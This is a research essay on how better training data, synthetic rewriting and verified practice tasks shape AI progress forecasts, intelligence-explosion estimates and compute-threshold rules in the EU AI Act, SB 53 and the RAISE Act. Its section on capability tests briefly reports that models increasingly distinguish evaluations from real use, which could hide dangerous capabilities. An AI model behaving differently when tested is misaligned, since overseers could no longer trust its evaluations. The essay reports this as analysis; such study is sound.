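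*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that developers can repeat a small collection of especially useful text much more when they mix it with generic text.

### Learning more from the same text

Better training methods can also get more from a fixed dataset. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With a standard recipe, larger models and more passes over the data eventually raised the loss, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75.

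Their first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Their second improvement was ensembling, which meant training several models with different random seeds and averaging their predictions. They estimate that loss would fall to 3.17 with unlimited models of unlimited size. Matching that with the standard recipe would take 5.17 times as much text.

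The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation, but the researchers also trained an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. Distilling an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size preserved 83% of the improvement from ensembling.

These are algorithmic gains, because the text stays the same and only the training method changes. A regression like Ho and colleagues' would still count them as growth in effective data. The methods also use more compute to reduce the amount of text needed, so they make sense only when text is scarcer than compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the researchers' tuning rule implies, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass over the same 200 million tokens.

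Changing the type of model may also help, which would be another algorithmic gain. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden words, get more from repeated text than models that always predict the next word.

### Rewriting text with models

Synthetic data is the main hope for continued gains in pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested it by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic data, either by rewriting web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, or by writing new textbook chapters from keywords. The researchers then measured the trained models' loss on a range of human-written text.

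| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third rewritten pages | Same loss with 5–10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The 5- to 10-fold gain overstates the saving in total compute because it leaves out the compute used to write the synthetic text. If a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a third of them written by a 7-billion-parameter model, training would take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP and writing another 4.7 × 10²⁰. Counting both reduces the gain to about 3- to 6-fold, although later models could reuse the text. The gain was also measured against unfiltered web text, so ordinary filtering might have achieved part of it.

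The poor results for textbooks don't necessarily contradict the success of Microsoft's Phi models. Kang and colleagues measured loss on general text, whereas the evidence for Phi comes from benchmark scores.

Repeatedly rewriting the same pages has diminishing returns. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) started with 200 million tokens of web text and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each page up to 32 times. This had the same effect as using 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain had nearly levelled off by 32 rewrites. The rewrites averaged about 700 tokens each, so it took about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens to match the effect of 96 million extra real ones, a ratio of almost 40 to 1.

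Changing the format increased the gain from the same number of generations. Joining all the versions of a page into one long document raised the gain to 1.64-fold. Splitting a page into pieces and inserting an explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80-fold, with less sign of levelling off. So there may be better ways to use synthetic text that nobody has tried.

Whether rewriting helps at the frontier is much less certain. Qin and colleagues predict that it stops working for models with 7 billion parameters or more, while Kim and colleagues found that it helped a larger model more than a smaller one. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues' larger model still had only 200 million tokens of real text. In Qin and colleagues' fitted law, the benefit of rewriting falls steeply as the amount of real text grows, but rises slightly with model size if that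 amount stays fixed. Rewriting therefore seems most useful when a model has very little real text for its size, as in a specialised field.

Their prediction may still be too pessimistic, because their rewriting model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote more useful text than a 3-billion-parameter one.

Lack of variety also limits the gains from data. Kazdan and colleagues measured how closely each document in a collection resembles its nearest neighbour, and found that near-duplicates are more common in large collections than the trend in smaller ones would predict. A fully synthetic collection departed from this trend at about a tenth of the size at which FineWeb-Edu did.

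### When a model's own output adds information

A common objection to synthetic data is that a model can't learn anything new from itself. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, gives this some support, because it implies that rewriting a text cannot add information about the world unless that information comes from another source.

However, the theorem limits how much information the text contains, not how much of it a model learns. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Loss fell from 3.57 to about 3.43. The researchers cite a theory that this works like averaging two models. In their 2026 paper on megadocs, they found that large ensembles reached almost the same limit with or without the generated text,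 which suggests that the generated text helped the model use existing information better but added no new information.

Having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite the training text lowered the limit for ensembles by at least 0.12. But Llama had learned from trillions of tokens that the small models never saw, so some of the improvement could come from its knowledge. A developer who already has a model like Llama can still benefit, but the result is weaker evidence about whether the most capable model could improve by rewriting its own training text.

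Checking a model's output can add information that neither the model nor its training text contained. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems. If it trains on all its answers, it mostly learns to keep solving about 20%. It has more to learn if a program first removes the wrong answers, because every remaining example is correct. A yes-or-no result supplies at most one bit per attempt, but that bit comes from outside the model, for example from running the code it wrote.

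The checker has to be right about things that the model gets wrong. A second model that makes the same mistakes will approve the same wrong answers and add little. Checking also matters less when a stronger model supplies the examples, which may be why Guha and colleagues found no significant gain from removing wrong answers.

When models train on text generated by earlier models, without outside checks or real text, quality can decline over successive generations, a problem known as model collapse. Rare facts are the most vulnerable because a model that seldom mentions them gives its successor little chance to learn them. Kang and colleagues saw no such decline when they trained models on rewritten pages, though their results with generated textbook-style text partly resembled it. They tested only one generation, so their results don't show what happens after several.

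### New examples, new tasks and stronger models

People can always write more expert examples and practice tasks, but adding the same number each year does not produce a constant rate of improvement. If a company buys a million examples every year, its collection grows by 100% in the second year, 50% in the third and only 11% in the tenth. To keep improving at the same rate, the company must buy more each year or find examples that improve its models more.

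Stronger models could sustain the gains by writing better training examples for their successors, but there is little evidence of this for rewriting web pages. Kang and colleagues found that text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no more useful than text from an 8-billion-parameter one, and sometimes less useful. Kim and colleagues cite several other reports that increasing the size of the rewriting model stops helping beyond a certain point.

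Tasks with checkable answers are more promising. A stronger model can solve problems its predecessor couldn't, and each verified solution becomes new training data. AlphaZero improved this way by playing against itself, because its opponent was always as strong as it was. Most other fields have no built-in source of harder problems. Once a model solves nearly all the available tasks, it has little more to learn from them, so continued progress depends on a supply of harder tasks with reliable checks.

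### Automating the search for better data

Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining data seem to have come from work that automated researchers could do. An automated researcher could write a new filter, train a small model on the filtered data, measure its performance and try again. This work requires many experiments but not necessarily much theoretical insight, so AI systems could speed it up a lot.

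The main limit is the compute these experiments need. Qin and colleagues used more than 250,000 H100 hours to study just two ways of extending a dataset, in models with at most 600 million parameters. Faster researchers might choose better training runs, but each run would still need as much compute.

A large laboratory could easily run thousands of small tests to compare datasets. Each 150-million-parameter run in *DataDecide* used 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so 10,000 tests of that size would use less than 0.03% of the compute in a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run. But tests that small sometimes favour the worse dataset, and some of the top dataset's lead among 10,000 noisy results would be due to luck.

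More reliable tests take far more compute. If each used 1% as much as the full training run, a hundred would use as much as the run itself, so automated researchers would still have to rely mostly on small experiments.

If AI research were automated, better filters would still choose from the same stock of text, so faster research on filtering would mainly bring developers to the limit of that stock sooner. But automated researchers who could write harder practice tasks and reliable checkers would add to the supply of training data.

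## What data-driven gains mean for forecasts

Many forecasts treat software progress as a single number. The forecaster multiplies the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly gain in efficiency to get the growth in effective compute, then uses past results to convert effective compute into capability. Whether the efficiency gain comes from data or algorithms makes no difference as long as both factors hold steady, but it starts to matter if gains from data slow down, speed up or help with only some tasks.

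Suppose compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If data supplies two-thirds of the efficiency gain on a log scale, it contributes a factor of 3^(2/3), or about 2.1, and algorithms contribute 3^(1/3), or about 1.4. If the gains from data then stop, effective compute grows only about 7-fold a year. If instead AI systems become good at producing training data and the gains from data come twice as fast, data's factor rises to 3^(4/3), or about 4.3, and effective compute grows about 31-fold a year.

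One common measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They found that the time horizon grows roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, and their model assumes that effective compute works the same way. A tenfold increase then makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. For the example above, this gives:

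| Gains from data | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time until effective compute has grown 1,000-fold | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 15-fold | 2.6 years | 6.8 months |
| Stop | 7.2-fold | 3.5 years | 9.3 months |
| Come twice as fast | 31-fold | 2.0 years | 5.3 months |

Losing all gains from data would delay the forecast by less than a year in this example, because growth in compute supplies most of the total. The loss matters more if efficiency improves faster. With Anson Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain, losing the data gains would cut growth in effective compute from 50-fold to 11-fold. The two-thirds share attributed to data is only an illustration. Patel and Han's experiment is compatible with shares from 29% to 88%, which would leave growth of about 11-fold and 6-fold, respectively, in the original example.

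A one-time gain from data has a limited effect on long-range forecasts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that such forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting level. A single tenfold gain in efficiency lengthens the horizon by about one and a half doublings, which brings every later milestone forward by 10 or 11 months if the doubling time is seven months. A lasting change in the doubling time shifts distant milestones much more than near ones.

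### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know what happens if companies can't keep expanding their compute at the current pace. In their model, software progress depends on experiments, which also need compute. With A for software efficiency and E for the compute used in experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ describes how much running more experiments helps, and β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If experiments and training runs keep the same shares of a company's compute, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

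If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending projections, the forecast date for models to reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Including human researchers as a second input changes little, since halving compute growth still slows growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

Recent progress has been faster than the trend behind these dates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. If that continues, models will complete tasks several months long by mid-2028. Unless compute growth sped up to match, something else must have contributed, and better practice tasks are an obvious candidate.

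Gains from data could also weaken the link between compute and progress, because experts can write examples and checkers without extra chips. Suppose compute growth in the earlier example falls from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, which is half the rate on a log scale. If all software progress slows in proportion, effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. If gains from data continue at their old pace and only other software progress slows, it grows 5.6-fold. The actual rate is probably between these, since developers need compute for experiments to find out which data helps.

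### When AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues treat compute as the only bottleneck, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI systems would take over AI research and improve their own software. The better software would provide more or better automated researchers, so progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts better data as part of software.

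Forethought illustrates the idea with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates.

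The returns to research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, and if r is 3, each takes 37% less time.

Forethought's best guess for r is 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 after allowing for a fixed stock of chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for three areas of AI research and got central values of 1.2 to 1.9, with wide uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that at such values, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about 1.5 years, provided r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence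 explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

Ho and Whitfill are more cautious about their own figures. If a shortage of compute for experiments limits research as much as compute's share of research spending suggests, r falls by a factor of three, which puts all their central estimates below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the strength of this limit depends on whether research labour can substitute for compute. They estimate that labour substitutes easily if all research compute counts as the input, but hardly at all if only the largest-scale experiments count.

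### How data changes the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Suppose r is 1.9 and two-thirds of the efficiency growth came from data. If automated researchers can produce similar gains from data, r stays at 1.9. It falls to about 0.6 if they can't, for instance because the earlier gains relied on a growing supply of human-written text. Ho and Whitfill accept that an explosion could be less likely if much of the growth came from data, but they add that AI systems could improve data themselves by filtering it, writing more varied problems and building practice environments.

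In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho worries more about gains from algorithms. Much past progress may have come from using a few ideas, such as the transformer, with ever more compute. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not get those gains, so estimates of r based on past progress would be too high. Ho suggests that gains from data might not have this limit, and that better practice environments alone could perhaps sustain an explosion. He doesn't know how far this could go, and notes that gains from data may also depend on scale.

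These arguments are compatible. If data accounts for a large share of recent progress, an intelligence explosion is less likely than if the progress had come from algorithms that an automated researcher could invent, but more likely than if it had come from algorithms that only help in larger training runs. The forecast also depends on whether the data gains came from filtering, which is limited by the stock of text, or from writing new tasks.

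Ho also thinks earlier estimates of r assumed too little software progress. Replacing a threefold yearly gain with his guess of tenfold would roughly double r. Even so, he now considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question. He sees about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can substitute for a strong one. The paper's model instead requires two kinds of progress: efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, and capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, while gains in efficiency alone leave humans with tasks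 that slow down the rest of the research.

Progress in efficiency and progress in capability have separate returns, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year) by 0.86, the growth rate of research staff. For capability, Tadepalli starts from the growth of METR's time horizon and attributes 46% of it to software. The distribution of task lengths then determines how quickly the share of work left to humans shrinks.

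| Condition | Central estimate of returns | 95% interval | Simulations that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

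This rate depends heavily on whether it includes gains from better data. Tadepalli averages four estimates. Two of them, based on the falling price of running open models and on Ho and colleagues' regression, can include these gains. The other two, Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for image recognition and the scale-independent part of Gundlach and colleagues' total, largely exclude them. With Tadepalli's weights, the estimates that can include data gains give efficiency returns of about 1.3, and the others about 0.6.

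That difference doesn't isolate data's contribution, because the four estimates cover different periods and kinds of model, and the image-recognition figure alone gives returns of 1.07. Still, an explosion looks considerably more plausible if gains from data count and can continue. Tadepalli's model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions hold.

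### Uneven progress

Better data often helps some tasks more than others. Training on FineWeb-Edu, for example, gives an advantage on exam questions but not on everyday physical reasoning. A single efficiency factor misses this difference because it implies that better software helps equally with every task. Suppose compute and algorithms together give 7.2-fold growth a year in every field, and better data multiplies that by 4 in mathematics and 1.2 in biology. Effective compute then grows about 29-fold a year in mathematics and 9-fold in biology. After three years, it has grown 37 times as much in mathematics as in biology.

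If gains come from better data, progress should be fastest where developers can buy good examples or check answers automatically. Chan and colleagues note that models can quickly test their attempts at mathematics, coding and AI research, while testing in biology may require slower, noisier or more expensive experiments. They think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count objects in an image.

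*State of play of AI progress*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, emphasises that AI is getting better at many tasks at once. These gains could still be task-specific, because developers can collect data for many tasks at the same time.

Uneven progress also complicates Tadepalli's estimate of capability, which assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length. If some tasks lack training data or reliable checks, AI may fail at them however short they are. In Tadepalli's model, even unlimited compute cannot raise research output above:

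L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. If AI never masters the last 10% of tasks, output can't exceed about 370 times what the human researchers would produce alone, using Tadepalli's central value for σ (0.61). If σ is 0, the limit is 10 times. Progress could still become much faster than it is today, but it could not accelerate forever.

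Beren Millidge argues that the need for so much specialised data is a reason to expect longer timelines. If developers have to pay experts for examples and build environments for each kind of task, he thinks their systems still lack the core ability to learn that an artificial general intelligence would need. He says that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and he doubts that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

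One reply is that models generalise beyond the tasks they practise. Ho sees this happening "to some extent" but can't say how much. In the contamination experiments described earlier, training on reworded problems from one set of short Python exercises also improved scores on another. This is only modest support, because generalising between two such sets is a small step compared with learning a new profession.

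A stronger reply is that developers may not need to cover every skill. Chan and colleagues think AI may automate AI research before most other work, because the research happens on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have detailed data on their own work. They cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Systems specialised in AI research could look for better learning methods and produce training data for other fields, so Millidge's argument might apply only until those systems are good enough to do this. Fields such as biology could still have to wait for physical experiments.

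## What data-driven gains mean for compute thresholds

Some laws give AI developers extra duties once a model's training compute passes a fixed threshold. Better data weakens these rules because developers can use it to reach the same capability with less compute and stay below the threshold.

### The laws and their reasons for using compute

The EU's AI Act has the lowest of these thresholds. A general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this number. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able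 to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

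The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give practical reasons for using compute. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also know this number early because they have to reserve chips in advance. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main pretraining run begins, whereas capability can be tested only once a model exists. Compute is also related to capability, though the Commission accepts that it is an imperfect proxy.

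Two unnamed models in the Commission's guidelines show how imperfectly training compute measures capability. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Only the smaller model passes 10²³ FLOP, the level the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Yet the larger model's predicted loss, using the scaling-law constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, is about 0.17 lower, even if every token is equally useful. Differences in data quality, which the compute estimate ignores, add to this error.

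### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today. Renting enough H100 chips would cost about $17 million, at $3 an hour per chip and the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples. The table shows what the same capability would take after three years at different rates of software progress:

| Yearly gain | Evidence for this rate | Compute after three years | Chip rental |
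|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's small pretraining experiment, scored on ten benchmarks | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $4.4 million |
| 3-fold | Regressions on models' loss from 2012 to 2023 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | $620,000 |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's guess for a fixed capability, including post-training | 10²² FLOP | $17,000 |

The lowest rate leaves out post-training and any gains that appear only in large runs, and selection bias may have distorted the middle rate. Ho's guess is closest to what a regulator wants to know, but it is the least certain. At his range of 2- to 50-fold a year, the compute needed after three years would be between 8 × 10¹⁹ and about 10²⁴ FLOP.

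Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall among major developers over about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. This supports the faster rates, although it applies to a low score on a single benchmark.

None of these figures measures the skills that worry regulators most, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Because gains from data are often specific to a subject, the compute needed for such a skill could fall slowly for years and then drop sharply once someone assembles good training examples for it.

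### Catching the frontier or catching a danger

How much this erosion matters depends on which models the threshold is meant to identify. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that level to rise over time. Efficiency gains only slightly weaken a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models, because the leading developers use them too and still train with the most compute.

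Compute accounts for most of the best models' performance, and Mertens and colleagues found that its share rose over the period they studied. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from post-training, though more compute in initial training still helps.

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Efficiency would have to improve 50-fold before a model below the EU's threshold could match a model trained with that much compute. This would take 1.7 years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, 3.6 years at threefold and 8.7 years at 1.57-fold. By then, the leading developers would probably have much more capable models.

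The EU's more immediate problem is that too many models pass the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to contest the classification. The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*), but as of April it had not committed to a change.

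Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to single out the most advanced models, but much less sense if it is to prevent a particular kind of harm. Suppose software efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2023, the year the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from. A model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP today can then do what would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. If the EU raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, a model just under it could do what would have taken about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2023.

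California's law targets particular harms. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, includes contributing to the death or serious injury of at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. A model that could do this remains just as dangerous when a more capable model is released. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

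### Why gains from data are a particular problem

Some efficiency gains mainly help developers who are already above the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has benefited companies with a lot of compute more than smaller ones, because the largest gains they found grow with scale.

Better training data may improve models below a compute threshold more than models far above it. Anyone can download a curated dataset such as DCLM-Baseline and train a better model with the same compute, and strict filtering seems to help most when compute is limited. Data does not always spread more easily than training methods, though, since published methods spread too and some of the best data is private.

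Good fine-tuning examples are even harder to detect with a compute rule. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition with a fine-tuning run of only about 10¹⁹ FLOP. If Alibaba trained the original 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, a third of its compute would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times as much.

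The rule is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, since thousands of companies adapt models for harmless purposes. But it misses the rare case in which a small, well-chosen dataset adds a dangerous skill.

### Counting synthetic data and teacher models

When a developer trains on text from another model, somebody has to decide whose compute counts. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. This covers discarded drafts. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Developers may leave out:

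- the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data
- the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation
- research that helped only by teaching people something, such as experiments that led to a more efficient training method

These rules can decide the result for a model near the threshold. Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's number. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters wrote 3 trillion of those tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

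| Source of the synthetic text | Compute that counts | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| A public dataset | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Generated privately, with every draft kept | 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| Generated privately, with one draft in ten kept | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |

The training text and the finished model could be identical in all three cases. The wording even seems to let a developer leave out the compute used to generate its own synthetic text by publishing that text. The Commission exempts public synthetic text because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That is a fair practical point, since a developer who scrapes the web can't know which pages a model wrote or how much compute was used to generate them.

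Leaving out the teacher's training has a larger effect. If the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, counting that compute would put every student over the threshold, however small or weak. The exemption avoids that absurd result, but a student can then acquire much of a frontier model's skill in some subject while its developer reports a small fraction of the compute behind it.

Counting only the compute used to generate the teacher's text doesn't close this gap. If a developer collected 400 billion tokens from a closed model that uses a trillion parameters per token, generating them would add 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 8% of the EU's threshold. The developer would also have to guess this figure because it wouldn't know the closed model's size.

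The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 dealt with distillation more directly, by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. This would include a large effort to copy a leading model, but probably not a set of small student models like DeepSeek's, which needed only a few billion tokens of teacher output.

The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure, so small differences in counting matter less than they might seem. In the second row of the table, a developer who honestly estimated 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be well within that margin. The difficulty of checking developers' figures is a more serious weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November 2026, which points out that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. The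 letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify compute claims. Synthetic data makes verification harder, since a developer may generate it over many months on chips that also serve customers.

### Whether to keep compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against the current thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models regularly outperform older, larger ones, partly because of better data, and techniques applied after pretraining add capability with little training compute. If governments use compute at all, she would prefer thresholds that change over time, combined with other measures of risk.

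Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They would use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, because it is measurable, available early and related to risk. They think compute alone should not determine which safety measures a developer must take, and they accept that governments will need to update the threshold as efficiency improves.

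Both sides agree that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, and they differ mainly on whether compute is still useful enough to be the first criterion. The evidence on data supports Hooker for models well below the frontier, where a good dataset or a strong teacher model can replace a lot of compute. At the frontier it supports Heim and Koessler, because nobody has yet found a way to replace the largest training runs with better text.

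The AI Act's compute threshold works more like Heim and Koessler's filter than a strict cutoff. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission advises including information about data curation as evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could use this power to designate an unusually efficient model, but only if officials find out about it.

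Capability tests would measure the danger more directly than compute does, and developers couldn't avoid them by using better data to save compute. But the tests are expensive and come late. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Regulators also can't test every model thoroughly, and compute is one of the few cheap ways to decide which to test first.

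Another option is to regulate companies by size, as SB 53 partly does. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a "large frontier developer" must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. A revenue threshold doesn't become outdated when training gets more efficient. But SB 53 applies this test on top of the compute threshold, so it narrows the group with the heaviest duties and does nothing about a small company with an efficient model.

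Regulators could instead revise the threshold regularly. The AI Act requires the Commission to do so when necessary, and lists "algorithmic improvements" and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. It doesn't mention better data, though the wording is broad enough to include it. A fixed schedule would be hard to justify. Cutting the threshold threefold a year would bring it to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, well below the compute Meta used for Llama 3 8B in 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, even that threshold would be 37 times too high.
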